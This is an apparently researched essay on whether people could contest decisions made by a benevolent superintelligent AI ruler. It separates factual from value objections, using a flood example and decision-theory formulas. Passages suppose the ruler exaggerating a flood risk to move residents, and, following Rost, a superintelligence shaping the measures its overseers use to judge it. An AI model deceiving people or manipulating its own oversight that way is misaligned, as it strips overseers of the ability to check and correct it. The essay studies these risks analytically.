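# Contesting a superintelligent ruler: disputes about facts and disputes about what people value

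## Two kinds of objection to a ruler's decision

A superintelligent ruler is an artificial intelligence that makes binding decisions for people and reasons far better than any of them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far exceeds human thinking in almost every field that matters, and Sparrow adopts this definition in *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023). No AI is such a ruler today, though narrower systems already rank speech and filter job applicants.

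The idea of a superintelligent ruler revives an old argument about guardianship, the political theorist Robert Dahl's name for rule by those who know best. Dahl objected that no group of people had ever shown the knowledge and virtue it would take. A superintelligent AI might have the knowledge. If it does, Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, the case against guardianship has to rest on something other than the guardians' ignorance. If the ruler also means well, what could the people it governs still object to, and could their objections ever succeed?

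### Why anyone would contest a benevolent ruler

Contestation means challenging a decision in a way that can get it changed. The most common reason to allow it, even under a kind and brilliant ruler, is that good systems still fail, and the people who live with the results are often the first to notice. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analysed 65 submissions to the Australian government about its proposed AI ethics framework. One submission warned that without contestation a failing system can go undetected for a long time. Others called contestation a democratic right, or a means to fairness and accountability. The submissions came mostly from universities and companies, so they are a poor guide to public opinion, but they agreed that contestation protects individuals against a stronger party. European data protection law already gives people a right to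 contest some decisions that software makes without human involvement.

The argument from error gets weaker as the ruler gets better, but an argument from republican political philosophy does not. On Philip Pettit's account, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, whether or not it ever does. Interference stops being arbitrary when the people subject to it can effectively contest it. Sparrow concludes that even a friendly superintelligence would be our master, just as the pets of kind owners are still pets. He argues that citizens must not only be heard but also be able to check a power that fails to convince them, as a last resort by overthrowing it, and he doubts that anyone could do this to a superintelligence.

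Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that the same reasoning counts against a perfectly good God, whom nobody could overthrow either. Anyone who would welcome such a God has to reject some step in Sparrow's argument. Luck's reply doesn't refute the argument, because a committed republican can object to God's rule too, but it makes it harder to defend the view that uncontrolled power is bad however it is used.

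Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, also argues that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a crisis of legitimacy, in which the people it governed would not believe in its right to rule. He cites social media as evidence. The platforms gave far more people a chance to speak, but the public still came to ask who had authorised a handful of firms to set the rules. Part of his remedy is "a credible second look", with an impartial review, a timetable, an explanation and redress. His argument is about whether people would accept a ruler, which doesn't settle whether it governs well, since people sometimes accept bad rulers and reject good ones.

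These are reasons to want contestation, but they don't explain how a challenge could succeed. Rost points out that Pettit developed his theory for a world in which challengers and rulers have roughly comparable minds, and that nobody has worked out what control through contestation means when one side is vastly more capable. A challenge's chance of success may depend on which part of the decision a person disputes.

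### The three inputs

Suppose the ruler decides by the standard theory of rational choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act, for one person, as an average of the utilities of its possible outcomes in which likelier outcomes count for more. A ruler has many people to consider and must combine their expected utilities into a single score for each act:

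V(a) = Σᵢ wᵢ × [ Σₒ P(o | a) × uᵢ(o) ]

The ruler chooses the available act *a* with the highest score, V(*a*). P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of a possible outcome *o* if the ruler performs *a*, and uᵢ(*o*) is a number for how much person *i* values that outcome. The weight wᵢ sets how much person *i* counts relative to everyone else. The inner Σ adds over outcomes to give each person's expected utility, and the outer Σ adds over people. The ruler therefore needs three inputs: probabilities of outcomes, each person's valuation of the outcomes, and a weight for each person.

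A well-known defence of adding people up like this is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Greaves sets out its three conditions in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. The first is that each individual's ranking of risky prospects obeys the axioms of expected utility theory, and the second is that the overall ranking does too. The third is that whenever one prospect is at least as good as another for everybody, it is at least as good overall, and strictly better overall if it is strictly better for somebody. If these conditions hold, the overall ranking matches a sum of individual expected utilities, given a suitable scale for each person. Critics dispute the conditions, and those who want extra priority for the worst off reject plain addition. But a ruler with a different rule would still need a forecast, an account of what people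 care about and some way of weighing one person's interests against another's.

The theorem also requires everyone to use the same probabilities, as *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) points out. It fails when people disagree about what is likely. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) reports impossibility results showing that, in general, no method can combine people's differing beliefs and utilities so that society respects unanimous preferences and still satisfies the axioms its members satisfy.

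The ruler avoids this by using its own forecast for everyone. The formula then includes each person's valuation of the outcomes, even if the ruler estimates it, but not their opinion about what will happen. So the set-up already treats disagreements about facts differently from disagreements about values, which leaves open whether it should.

### The flood case

The ruler orders a resident to leave a village beside a river that floods. It puts the chance of a flood at 0.3. It estimates that the resident values staying and keeping dry at 100, staying through a flood at 0, and moving at 80 whether or not the river floods.

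| | Flood (0.3) | No flood (0.7) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 100 | 70 |
| Move | 80 | 80 | 80 |

Staying is worth 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 100 = 70, so moving is better by 10. When only the resident's interests count, the resident's weight multiplies both rows equally, so it doesn't change which option is better.

The 100 and the 0 are a choice of scale, like the fixed points on a thermometer. Only the 80 is informative. It means the ruler thinks the resident would be indifferent between moving for certain and a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of a dry home and a 20 per cent chance of a flood.

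A factual objection challenges the ruler's data, probabilities or inferences. The resident might point to a faulty river gauge or a new embankment the ruler overlooked. If the flood risk is *p*, staying is worth 100 × (1 − *p*), which exceeds the 80 for leaving only when *p* is below 0.2. A correct objection that lowers the estimated risk from 0.3 to 0.25 would therefore not change the decision, and the resident would still have to leave.

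In a value objection, the challenger argues that the ruler has misread what they value. The resident accepts the gauge readings and the 0.3, but says that moving is worth 50. Any figure below 70 would make staying the better choice, and at 50, staying wins by 20. A figure of 50 means that this resident would rather stay than move as long as the flood risk is below 0.5. That is a preference, a ranking of one outcome above another. It may rest on a value, something the resident holds important and uses to form or judge preferences, such as living among lifelong neighbours.

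The ruler and the resident both rank the dry home first, the move second and the flood last, but they disagree about how much worse the move is than the dry home. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example, in which a walker must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Two sets of utilities can rank the walker's outcomes identically but lead to opposite decisions about the umbrella. A ruler that had learned only the order of the resident's preferences would therefore not know enough to decide.

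A weighting objection disputes how much one person's interests count against another's. It arises only when the order also affects someone else, such as a rescuer who would have to fetch the resident by boat. The resident might accept every probability and every valuation, including the rescuer's, and still object that the ruler gives the rescuer's danger too much weight.

Mononen notes in *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that, in Harsanyi's theorem, nobody can separate a person's weight from that person's utilities. Doubling all the resident's utilities and halving the resident's weight leaves every act's score unchanged. So a resident who claims to care more about everything than the ruler supposes has a complaint that is as much about weight as about value. The claim that moving is worth 50 is different, because it changes the value of moving relative to the other two outcomes,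 which no change of weight can do.

### Tastes and beliefs

Economists have distinguished questions of fact from questions of value. Gilboa and colleagues compare two trades. Alice prefers apples and Bob prefers bananas, so they swap fruit and both are better off. Ann thinks there is a 2/3 chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, Bill thinks the chance is 1/3, and they bet a dollar each. Both expect to gain, but they cannot both be right about oil, whereas "tastes cannot be wrong". Greaves reports that Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont similarly held that people are sovereign over their tastes, but that their empirical beliefs do not deserve such deference.

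The example is awkward because the two trades have exactly the same equations, so mathematics alone does not distinguish a belief from a taste. Gilboa and colleagues say openly that they are assuming probabilities and utilities to be different kinds of thing. People's behaviour does not always show which is at work either. Two neighbours might both refuse to leave the village, one because she puts the flood risk at 0.1 and the other because moving is worth only 50 to him. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls such agreement spurious because it hides a disagreement about reasons, and denies that it should bind whoever decides for the group. A ruler that only counted the two refusals would miss that it can check her flood estimate against the river data.

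Mongin also doubts that people's tastes can prove much. Someone who prefers reading to exercise has not shown that they ought to read, and a smoker may prefer to go on smoking although stopping would be better for them. It therefore matters whether uᵢ measures preference or welfare. Most decision theorists now take utility to measure preference, but the philosopher John Broome takes it to measure what is objectively better. If the ruler scores the resident's welfare, the resident who says 50 may be honestly mistaken about their own good. But a value objection concerns what the resident cares about, so a ruler that scores welfare is measuring something else and should explain why.

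### What "cannot be out-argued" might mean

The central question is whether a superior reasoner can defeat an objection about values. There are four main views on who has authority over such objections. The first is that people set the ends and the ruler chooses the means. The second is that people have first-person authority, which means that others may not dismiss what they say about their own current minds as they would ordinary testimony. The third is that the ruler can know what people want better than they do. The fourth is that people have standing, a right to have an objection count whether or not it is correct.

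Their defenders can misunderstand one another because "cannot be out-argued" is ambiguous. It may mean that no intelligence, however great, could have better grounds for a figure than the resident has for the 50. This is a claim about evidence, and evidence could count against it. The ruler might know how the resident's former neighbours felt a year after they moved, or how the resident felt after an earlier move.

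It may instead mean that the ruler cannot persuade the resident, which is a matter of psychology. A resident might stick to 50 despite excellent evidence for 80, or be persuaded at once by a fluent speech that offers no evidence or reasons. An onlooker could not tell from either reaction what moving is really worth to the resident.

Or it may mean that the ruler has no right to replace the resident's figure with its own, even if it knew that moving was worth 80 and could persuade the resident. The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of inferring a right to command from greater knowledge. Rost sees the same distinction in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a commercial program that predicts reoffending. The court required warnings about the program's limits and said that judges could use it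 to inform a sentence but not to determine one. Pettit makes a similar point about paternalism. In a passage that Luck quotes, he says that someone who imposes their own reading of another person's interests, and discounts that person's reading as inferior, dominates that person.

But if the resident has a right to decide which risks to run at home, that right might also cover a mistaken belief that the river will not rise. Anyone who defends the value objection on this ground has to explain why the right protects the man who says 50 but not the woman next door who says 0.1.

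## Why a superior reasoner may win every dispute about facts

A resident who disputes the ruler's flood forecast is arguing with a better forecaster. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposed a general rule for such situations, which he called the principle of epistemic deference. An entry on the EA Forum summarises the principle as saying that a superintelligence is more likely than humans to have true beliefs, so people should defer to it where they can, accepting its judgment in place of their own.

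Most people already defer to doctors, lawyers and auditors without following their reasoning. Lange (2025) argues in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that some AI systems could earn the same deference. He calls a system an artificial epistemic authority if it is much better placed than its users to find the truth in some domain and its users correctly recognise this. He thinks few current systems qualify. The closest are medical imaging tools that have passed rigorous clinical tests and let doctors question odd results.

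*Experts or Authorities?* (2024) takes the opposite view, that accurate prediction does not make an AI system a genuine expert. That may be right about the word "expert", but the resident only wants to know whether the river will rise, and for that purpose a forecaster that is right more often is worth following. A superintelligent ruler would be better placed than people to judge the facts in almost every domain, though it is less clear whether people could correctly recognise this.

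### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Philosophers disagree about what deferring to an authority involves. On the preemption account, which Linda Zagzebski defends for human authorities, the authority's judgment replaces one's own reasons. On the total evidence account, one adds it to those reasons and may give it great weight.

The main argument for preemption is based on track records. Suppose the ruler and the resident each answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions about the river. The ruler gets 950 right, the resident gets 700 right, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on about 320 questions, and the ruler will be right on 285 of those. A resident who always adopts the ruler's answer scores 950, while one who keeps their own answer in a random half of the disagreements scores only 825.

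Lange replies with three objections that philosophers had already raised against deferring to human experts. He thinks all three get worse with AI. First, authorities are fallible and may have missed something a layperson knows. When an opaque system is usually right, people tend to assume it has already considered their reasons, so they may never mention the one it missed. Second, preemption can trap people under a corrupt authority. A human expert who is going wrong may hesitate or break the field's standards, but an AI system may give no such signs, and it may also control what its users read. Third, someone who discards their own reasons and gets only a verdict has no reasons left. Lange's example is a doctor who stops thinking about a diagnosis because a machine has supplied one, and who doesn't know which features of the case most affected the machine's answer.

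As the ruler improves, it will overlook fewer reasons, but people will have just as much cause to worry about corruption. If they read only what the ruler shows them, they could not tell if it stopped being reliable.

On the figures above, a resident who follows preemption should be 95 per cent confident in the ruler's answer even when the two disagree. But the resident's own answer is evidence too, and when they disagree the ruler is right 285 times out of 320, or 89 per cent of the time. The total evidence account therefore gives a more accurate degree of confidence, but it still favours the ruler's answer. To justify a different answer, the resident needs strong evidence that the ruler lacks. Any evidence the ruler has already weighed properly is reflected in its verdict, so adding it again would count it twice.

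Lange sides with total evidence, and his working rule is to defer unless the question lies outside the domain in which the system has proved itself, there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable human or AI disagrees, or the user has reasons that the system plausibly did not consider. This is closer to preemption than the name "total evidence" suggests, since the user ordinarily adopts the system's answer. In a later paper, *Calibrated Epistemic Deference to Conversational AI in Mental Healthcare*, Lange weights an AI's output by its demonstrated reliability, which fits the name better. He also argues for keeping people involved because experts who always defer lose the skill to notice when the system fails.

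The exceptions for unfamiliar domains and for human experts who disagree would rarely apply to a superintelligent ruler. But a second AI of similar ability might still dispute the forecast, and the resident might know about an embankment that the ruler has overlooked.

### Winning an argument and being right

So far the case for deferring rests on the ruler's accuracy. The ruler will also be very good at arguing, so its victories in debate may add very little to that case, though it is easy to count them as further evidence.

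Suppose the resident thinks it equally likely that the new embankment will hold or fail, and a debater then convinces them that it will fail. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the debater's claim is true, given that the resident found it convincing:

P(true | convinced) = P(convinced | true) × P(true) / [P(convinced | true) × P(true) + P(convinced | false) × P(false)]

With even prior odds, P(true) and P(false) are both 0.5 and cancel out. Only the two rates of convincing matter.

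| | Convinces when right | Convinces when wrong | Probability it is right if it convinces | Probability it is right if it fails to convince |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary expert | 80% | 20% | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Brilliant debater | 99% | 95% | 0.51 | 0.17 |

The ordinary expert's success raises the resident's belief from 0.5 to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.80. The brilliant debater's success raises it only to 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.95), or about 0.51, because the debater succeeds 95 per cent of the time even when wrong. The debater's failure is stronger evidence than its success, because it fails 5 per cent of the time when wrong and only 1 per cent when right. A resident who remains unconvinced should therefore put the chance that the debater is right at 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.05), or about 0.17.

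Chatbots have already shown rates between these two. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied chatbots that argued for assigned answers to reasoning questions. When the chatbot disagreed with a student in a first conversation, it persuaded the student 84 per cent of the time if its answer was true and 57 per cent if it was false. At those rates, if the chatbot's answer was equally likely to be true or false beforehand, persuading the student would raise the probability that it was true to about 0.60.

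In the Slate Star Codex post *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes being persuaded by arguments he could not evaluate. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's pseudohistory and thought it obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed devastating, and the replies to them, which seemed just as good. He escaped only by reading other cranks, whose theories were nearly as persuasive but could not all be true. He concluded that his sense of being convinced was worthless in ancient history, and he went back to trusting the professors. Alexander admits that this policy has a drawback, because only people who act on strange arguments can discover that something basic is wrong.

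The philosopher Jeremy Fantl defends a similar stubbornness in *The Limitations of the Open Mind*. He argues that people can know an argument is misleading without being able to find the flaw, because often the best explanation is that they are right and someone clever has built a deceptive case against them. He even holds that lacking expertise in an argument's methods can be a way to know that it is misleading.

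This lets the resident lose a debate without having to change their mind, but it doesn't make them right about the river. Fantl's defence applies to people who already know something, and a resident facing a far better forecaster probably doesn't know that the embankment will hold. Alexander's solution was to rely on the professors, but the nearest thing to a professor in the village is the ruler the resident is arguing with.

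### What makes the ruler's word good evidence

Unlike the brilliant debater in the table, who will argue for a claim whether or not it is true, an honest ruler asserts only what it believes. Suppose it says that the embankment will fail in 99 per cent of the cases where it will fail, and in 1 per cent of the cases where it will hold. A resident who had thought the two outcomes equally likely can then raise the probability of failure to 0.99 on the ruler's word, without listening to its argument. But people need a reason to believe the ruler is honest besides its own assurances. Good intentions don't guarantee honesty, since a well-meaning ruler might exaggerate a flood risk to get people out of their homes.

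If people can check a proof, they don't need to trust whoever found it. A checking procedure might pass only half of all true claims, because many truths are hard to prove, but just one false claim in a thousand. A pass would then raise the probability of a claim from 0.5 to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.001), or about 0.998. The procedure is far less likely than the brilliant debater to get a truth accepted, but a pass is much stronger evidence than the debater's win because falsehoods so rarely get through. Few disputes with a ruler are purely mathematical, though. A proof might show that a flood risk of 0.3 follows from the gauge readings and a model of the river, but not that the gauge works.

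People have to judge forecasts by the ruler's track record. A single year cannot show whether a 30 per cent forecast of a flood was right, but over many such forecasts floods should follow about 30 per cent of the time. Somebody other than the ruler has to report the outcomes. When the students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues never learned the right answers, a chatbot that had argued for the wrong answer in the previous four conversations still convinced them 89 per cent of the time in the fifth. A chatbot that had been right every time convinced them 90 per cent of the time.

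People should also test whether a system reasons better than they do before assuming that it does. Rost cites research which found that the program in *State v. Loomis* predicted reoffending no better than untrained volunteers who had very little information.

### When people cannot follow the ruler's reasoning

Rost's point about Pettit is part of a broader claim that theories of government in general assume such comparable minds, an assumption he calls cognitive comparability. John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only when citizens can follow and accept the reasons for it. Under Joseph Raz's weaker standard, an authority can be legitimate even if people cannot follow its reasoning, as long as obeying it helps them do what they already have reason to do. But they must still be able to judge its record.

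Rost distinguishes opaque reasoning from incomprehensible reasoning. People lack the tools to inspect opaque reasoning, though better tools might let them. They could not follow incomprehensible reasoning even if they could inspect all of it. Rost expects a superintelligence's reasoning to be incomprehensible, because its advantage would come from thinking in ways that people cannot.

This supports one part of the concession and undermines another. If people cannot follow the ruler's reasoning, they will not find its mistakes and will lose their arguments with it. But they will also find it harder to know that the ruler deserves to win. If it forecasts a flood and then strengthens the embankment, they can learn little from a dry year about whether the forecast was right. Rost adds that a superintelligence could foresee and shape the measures people use to judge it, and might be the only one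 able to tell whether those measures capture what people care about. The villagers could then lose every argument without having good grounds to concede any.

He also expects safeguards to fail together. A central bank may keep its reasoning to itself, but legislators can still question its governors, watch inflation and appoint someone else. Each check can make up for weakness in another. But they all depend on the legislators' ability to judge how well the bank is doing, so if legislators lost that ability, they would lose every check at once.

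This conclusion follows partly from a definition. Rost calls a gap in ability "radical" when overseers can no longer evaluate the authority well enough to keep the usual checks working, so it is unsurprising that the checks fail under such a gap. A superintelligent ruler might not create a radical gap on every subject, since people who understand no hydrology can still see whether their street has flooded. Rost suggests limiting such an authority to matters that people can judge by results, and having several AI systems check one another. People therefore have a strong reason to concede to the ruler on forecasts that it makes often and whose outcomes are easy to see. They have much less reason to concede on single predictions about the distant future, or on claims about what would have happened if the ruler had done nothing.

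### The factual objections people keep

Even a perfect reasoner can start from bad data. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!*, ask what information would let someone overturn an algorithm's decision, such as a refused loan. They start with a hidden fact *y* that the decision maker cares about, for example whether an applicant will repay. A decision is "normatively correct" if it matches *y*. The lender cannot see *y* in advance, so it estimates the probability of repayment from features *x*, such as income and existing debts, and approves the loan if that probability exceeds a threshold τ:

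approve if p(*x*) > τ

A decision is "epistemically correct" if it follows this rule with the true probability and the applicant's true features. The actual decision uses an estimated probability and whatever features the lender has on file, so a poor model or a faulty record can make it wrong. Someone can contest a decision "normatively" if it fails to match *y*, and "epistemically" if it differs from the epistemically correct decision. For example, approving a young applicant with a high salary and little debt may be epistemically correct but normatively incorrect if she later loses her job and defaults.

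Many researchers have hoped that explanations of a model's behaviour would help people contest its decisions. Freiesleben and colleagues examine three popular kinds. A counterfactual explanation describes a similar case in which the decision would have been different. LIME fits a simple linear formula to the model's outputs for cases close to the one being decided, showing which features push the result up or down. Anchors finds conditions under which the decision almost always stays the same in similar cases. Any of these might reveal something absurd, for instance that asking for a larger loan improves an applicant's chances.

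Such a clash with common sense is weaker evidence than it looks. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, even if common sense is right and some technical conditions hold, the clash shows only that the model makes an error somewhere near the applicant's case. With counterfactuals and Anchors, that error is a wrong decision, but with LIME it may be only a probability that is off by too little to change any decision. Most models make errors somewhere, and the applicant's own refusal may still be correct. Common sense can also be mistaken. For example, lenders have good reason to treat a 17-year-old differently from an almost identical 18-year-old, because only the older one can legally take out the loan.

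Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision. One is disagreement among equally good models, which they call predictive multiplicity. Suppose a lender could have trained 100 models equally supported by the data, and 70 would refuse an applicant while 30 would approve. Whichever answer is right, a model picked at random has at least a 30 per cent chance of being wrong. That is a good reason to review a refusal, but it doesn't show that the refusal was a mistake, since the 70 may be right. The disagreement would also carry less weight against a ruler that had good reason to think its own model was better than the alternatives.

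A second kind of evidence is a wrong entry in the applicant's file, if correcting it would change the result. To find one, the applicant needs to see the file and try out other values in the model. The third kind, overruling evidence, is a relevant fact that the model never considered. For example, a student accused of cheating might produce early drafts of the essay. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, with ideal prediction, considering more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. They argue that European data protection law can be read as giving people rights to all three kinds of evidence when a decision is fully automated.

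In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) ask only that people get enough information to trigger a review, not enough to win it. Even this is often difficult. In one of their examples, a hospital's model predicts that a vegan man called Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron, so the pattern does not fit him. If the model is 95 per cent accurate, he has to argue that his case is among the 5 per cent it gets wrong, which requires knowing a good deal about diet, iron and his own illness.

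Huang and Grote also point out that many counterfactuals are true of any one refusal, so an institution can choose to reveal the harmless ones. They propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own "what if" questions, with help from a case worker. Without a limit, the answers could expose private data or let someone reconstruct the model. For wrong records, they recommend simply asking people whether their file is correct.

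Counterfactuals are more useful for contesting discrimination. If a rejected applicant learns that they would have got an interview if they were white, that alone may be enough for them to demand a review. Their complaint is then about what the institution is allowed to consider, even if its prediction was accurate.

A superintelligent ruler would make fewer errors of inference, but it could still have a broken gauge or an out-of-date map. A resident who reports a new embankment may therefore change the ruler's decision without reasoning better than it does. The ruler still judges how much the embankment changes the flood risk. A well-meaning ruler would want such reports because they improve its forecasts. But as it gathers more data itself, people will less often know something it does not.

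Freiesleben and colleagues use the term "normative contestability" for decisions that misjudge a person's true state, such as refusing a loan to someone who would have repaid it. Despite the word "normative", an objection to such a decision is factual in the terms used here. They acknowledge that people can also dispute a decision maker's principles, or the threshold τ, but set those disputes aside.

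The threshold depends on the resident's values. In the flood case it was 0.2 for someone who values moving at 80 and 0.5 for someone who values it at 50, so improving the forecast could not determine which threshold to use.

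## The view that people set the ends and the ruler chooses the means

If the ruler forecasts the flood and the resident judges how good or bad moving would be for them, each does the part they seem better placed to do. Political thinkers proposed dividing government this way long before anyone imagined an AI as the expert. The division offers a simple defence of the value objection, because a ruler chosen for its knowledge of means has no special expertise in what people want. People can therefore correct it about what they want without being better reasoners.

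### The wearer and the shoemaker

John Stuart Mill gave an early argument for this in *On Liberty* (1859). He held that even the most ordinary person knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can, and cares most about their own well-being. Society, he argued, has to rely on general presumptions, which may be wrong, and an outsider may misapply even correct ones to a particular person.

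Mill compared what a person knows with what outsiders know, so a much better informed outsider would weaken his argument. He also counted people's circumstances among the things they know best, and many of these are matters of fact. A resident knows which stair is rotten and how long it takes to get an elderly parent into the car. Mill's argument therefore supports some factual objections as well as objections about values.

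John Dewey came closer to separating ends from means in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927). He wrote that the person wearing a shoe knows best that it pinches and where, even if the shoemaker is the better judge of how to mend it. Dewey thought experts who formed a ruling class would lose touch with the needs they were supposed to serve. He valued voting largely because it forces people to discuss their troubles first, which reveals those needs.

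In Dewey's comparison, the wearer learns by walking in a shoe that it pinches. This fits people complaining about results and getting them changed better than it fits people writing down all their ends in advance and leaving the means to the ruler.

### Dahl and Christiano on experts

Dahl argued against guardianship in a 1985 lecture on nuclear weapons, published in Spanish as *Las armas nucleares*, and returned to the subject in two chapters of *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989). In the lecture, he said that policy always requires moral judgment as well as "instrumental" knowledge of how the world works. He held that experts have no special claim to moral judgment and know little outside their own fields.

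Dahl also had an argument that doesn't depend on experts' limits, so it applies even to a superintelligent ruler, which would not be a narrow specialist. He borrowed an example from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which a flu will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One programme would certainly save 200. The other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Each saves 200 on average, so even a perfect forecaster could not choose between them without knowing how people feel about risking saving nobody for a chance to save everyone. Dahl concluded that such choices have no single correct answer for experts to find.

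He also distinguished delegating authority from giving it up for good. People can take back authority they have delegated, but they can recover it from guardians only by revolution. A ruler that chooses the means to other people's ends is therefore their delegate only while they can change those ends or dismiss the ruler.

Thomas Christiano (2015), in *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State*, describes how citizens in a democracy might choose society's aims and leave legislators and experts to work out how to achieve them. Citizens stay "in the driver's seat" if legislators and experts pursue those aims faithfully. The citizens' role must also leave them time for their work and families, and it would not if they had to learn enough social science to choose the means. Christiano adds that the aims must be reasonably definite, and that citizens must decide how to trade them off when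 they conflict.

Critics doubt that ordinary people are any better at choosing aims than at choosing means. The philosopher Jason Brennan argues in *Values-Only Voting?* (Bleeding Heart Libertarians, 2017) that bias and lack of interest spoil people's thinking about values as well as facts. Shaveko similarly objects to Dahl in *The democracy and substantive justice* (2024) that governing takes virtues and skills that some people inevitably have more of than others.

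Christiano accepts that some people may know more about which aims are worth pursuing. But people disagree so deeply about values that they share no public standard for identifying who does. If the state gave some citizens more power over aims, it would publicly favour their interests. This is an argument about treating people as equals, and it would apply even if the favoured citizens did know better.

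Brennan's other worry is that citizens could not tell whether the experts were doing their job. He compares citizens to a yacht owner who chooses the destination and leaves the sailing to a captain. The owner can see whether the yacht has arrived in Bermuda or Haiti. But if voters elect a party to reduce unemployment and unemployment doubles, the party may still have done as well as anyone could. Christiano now agrees that citizens need reasonable grounds for confidence in the experts. He thinks rival experts can provide those grounds by speaking up when a party relies on bad science. Under a superintelligent ruler, those rivals would have to be other AI systems.

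### Futarchy

In *Futarchy*, the economist Robin Hanson turns the division between ends and means into a detailed design for government. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he described democracy as a system for combining people's values and their information. He wants to replace only the part that handles information.

Under futarchy, voters elect representatives who define a measure of national welfare. It might start from GDP and add happiness, health, leisure, inequality and the state of the environment. When someone proposes a policy, speculators bet on what the measure will turn out to be if the policy becomes law and what it will be otherwise. The policy becomes law if the market clearly expects it to raise welfare:

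adopt if E[W | adopt] > E[W | reject]

Here W is the future value of the welfare measure, and E[W | adopt] is its expected value if the policy passes.

Suppose the welfare measure runs from 0 to 100 and the proposal is to build flood barriers. One contract pays $1 for each point of welfare measured ten years later, but only if the barriers go ahead. Otherwise, buyers get their money back. A second contract pays on the same terms if the government rejects the barriers. If the first trades at $62 and the second at $58, speculators expect the barriers to add four points, so the proposal passes and buyers of the second contract get a refund. If welfare turns out to be 65, someone who bought the first contract at $62 makes $3.

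The bets give people who know something a reason to act on it, and people who are often wrong lose money until they stop. Hanson points out that racetrack odds predict races better than racing experts do, and that betting markets consistently beat Hewlett-Packard's official forecasts of its own printer sales. But those questions resolve quickly. The effect of a law on national welfare is harder to forecast, and no country has tried futarchy.

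A superintelligent ruler could take the market's place by estimating both expected values itself. People could still object that the welfare measure leaves out something they care about or gives goods the wrong relative weights. They could also challenge the agencies that measure welfare afterwards, and report facts the ruler had missed. As under futarchy, they could not block a policy merely because they expected it to fail.

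Speculators in a market can profit from exposing one another's mistakes, but if the ruler's forecast replaces the market, the ruler has no rivals with that incentive. If the market stayed open, a resident who knew about a new embankment could bet against the ruler, and a persistent gap between the market's price and the ruler's estimate would be a reason for an inquiry.

Futarchy helps the resident with the 50 less than it first appears to, because the representatives define one measure for the whole country. This measure fixes both how much each outcome matters and how much each person counts. If it treats moving as worth 80 to people like the resident, the resident has to persuade a legislature to change it. For individuals to still be able to use the value objection, the ruler would have to let them set their own figures, at least for decisions that affect nobody else.

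### Ends that are too coarse to decide

People also care about how a ruler gets its results. Villagers might want to be safe from floods but object to soldiers dragging their neighbours out of bed. *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, Hanson's longer paper on futarchy, allows for this by letting the welfare measure count some actions as good or bad in themselves. But people would then have to think of every action they might mind. If they forgot to mention the soldiers, the ruler would see nothing wrong with sending them.

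Even when people have named everything relevant, their instructions may not settle a case. Suppose the villagers tell the ruler that they care about safety and keeping the community together, and that safety matters more. The ruler can move everyone or build an embankment, and it scores the options out of 100.

| | Safety | Community |
|---|---|---|
| Move everyone | 95 | 40 |
| Build an embankment | 80 | 65 |

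If λ is the weight on safety and 1 − λ the weight on community, moving is better when

95λ + 40(1 − λ) > 80λ + 65(1 − λ)

which means that λ must be above 0.625. "Safety matters more" tells the ruler only that λ is above 0.5. A weight of 0.55 favours the embankment and a weight of 0.7 favours moving, and both fit the instruction. If the ruler picks 0.7, it has made a value choice for the villagers while appearing only to choose the means.

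Christiano's requirement that citizens decide the trade-offs is meant to prevent this, but a full set would be enormous. If society could achieve each of ten aims to a low, medium or high degree, citizens would have 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations to rank. Brennan notes that voters choosing between economic growth and the environment also need to know how much of one they must sacrifice for the other, and that takes the expertise they were supposed to leave to others.

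Human officials already fill gaps in the ends people state. They usually share enough of the public's background to guess, for example, that nobody wants soldiers stationed in their bedrooms. Dewey feared, however, that a separate class of experts would guess badly. A superintelligent ruler might guess better than any official, but it would also choose among far more options, including some that nobody had in mind when they stated their ends.

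### Options that people cannot conceive

Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, argues that people may be unable to instruct a superintelligence sensibly even if it follows their instructions. It would have some options that humans could not have thought of. Since no human can give an example of such an option, he imagines humans who serve ants and writes short memoirs in their voices.

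In one memoir, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters that threaten a colony. They breed anteaters on vast farms and release them beside the ants so that they have more anteaters to spear. The ants could not have ruled this out because they have no concept of a farm. In another memoir, the humans may take only actions that ants would recognise. When a fungus strikes, they lead infected ants away from the colony, but they cannot develop an antifungal drug under this rule, and many colonies collapse.

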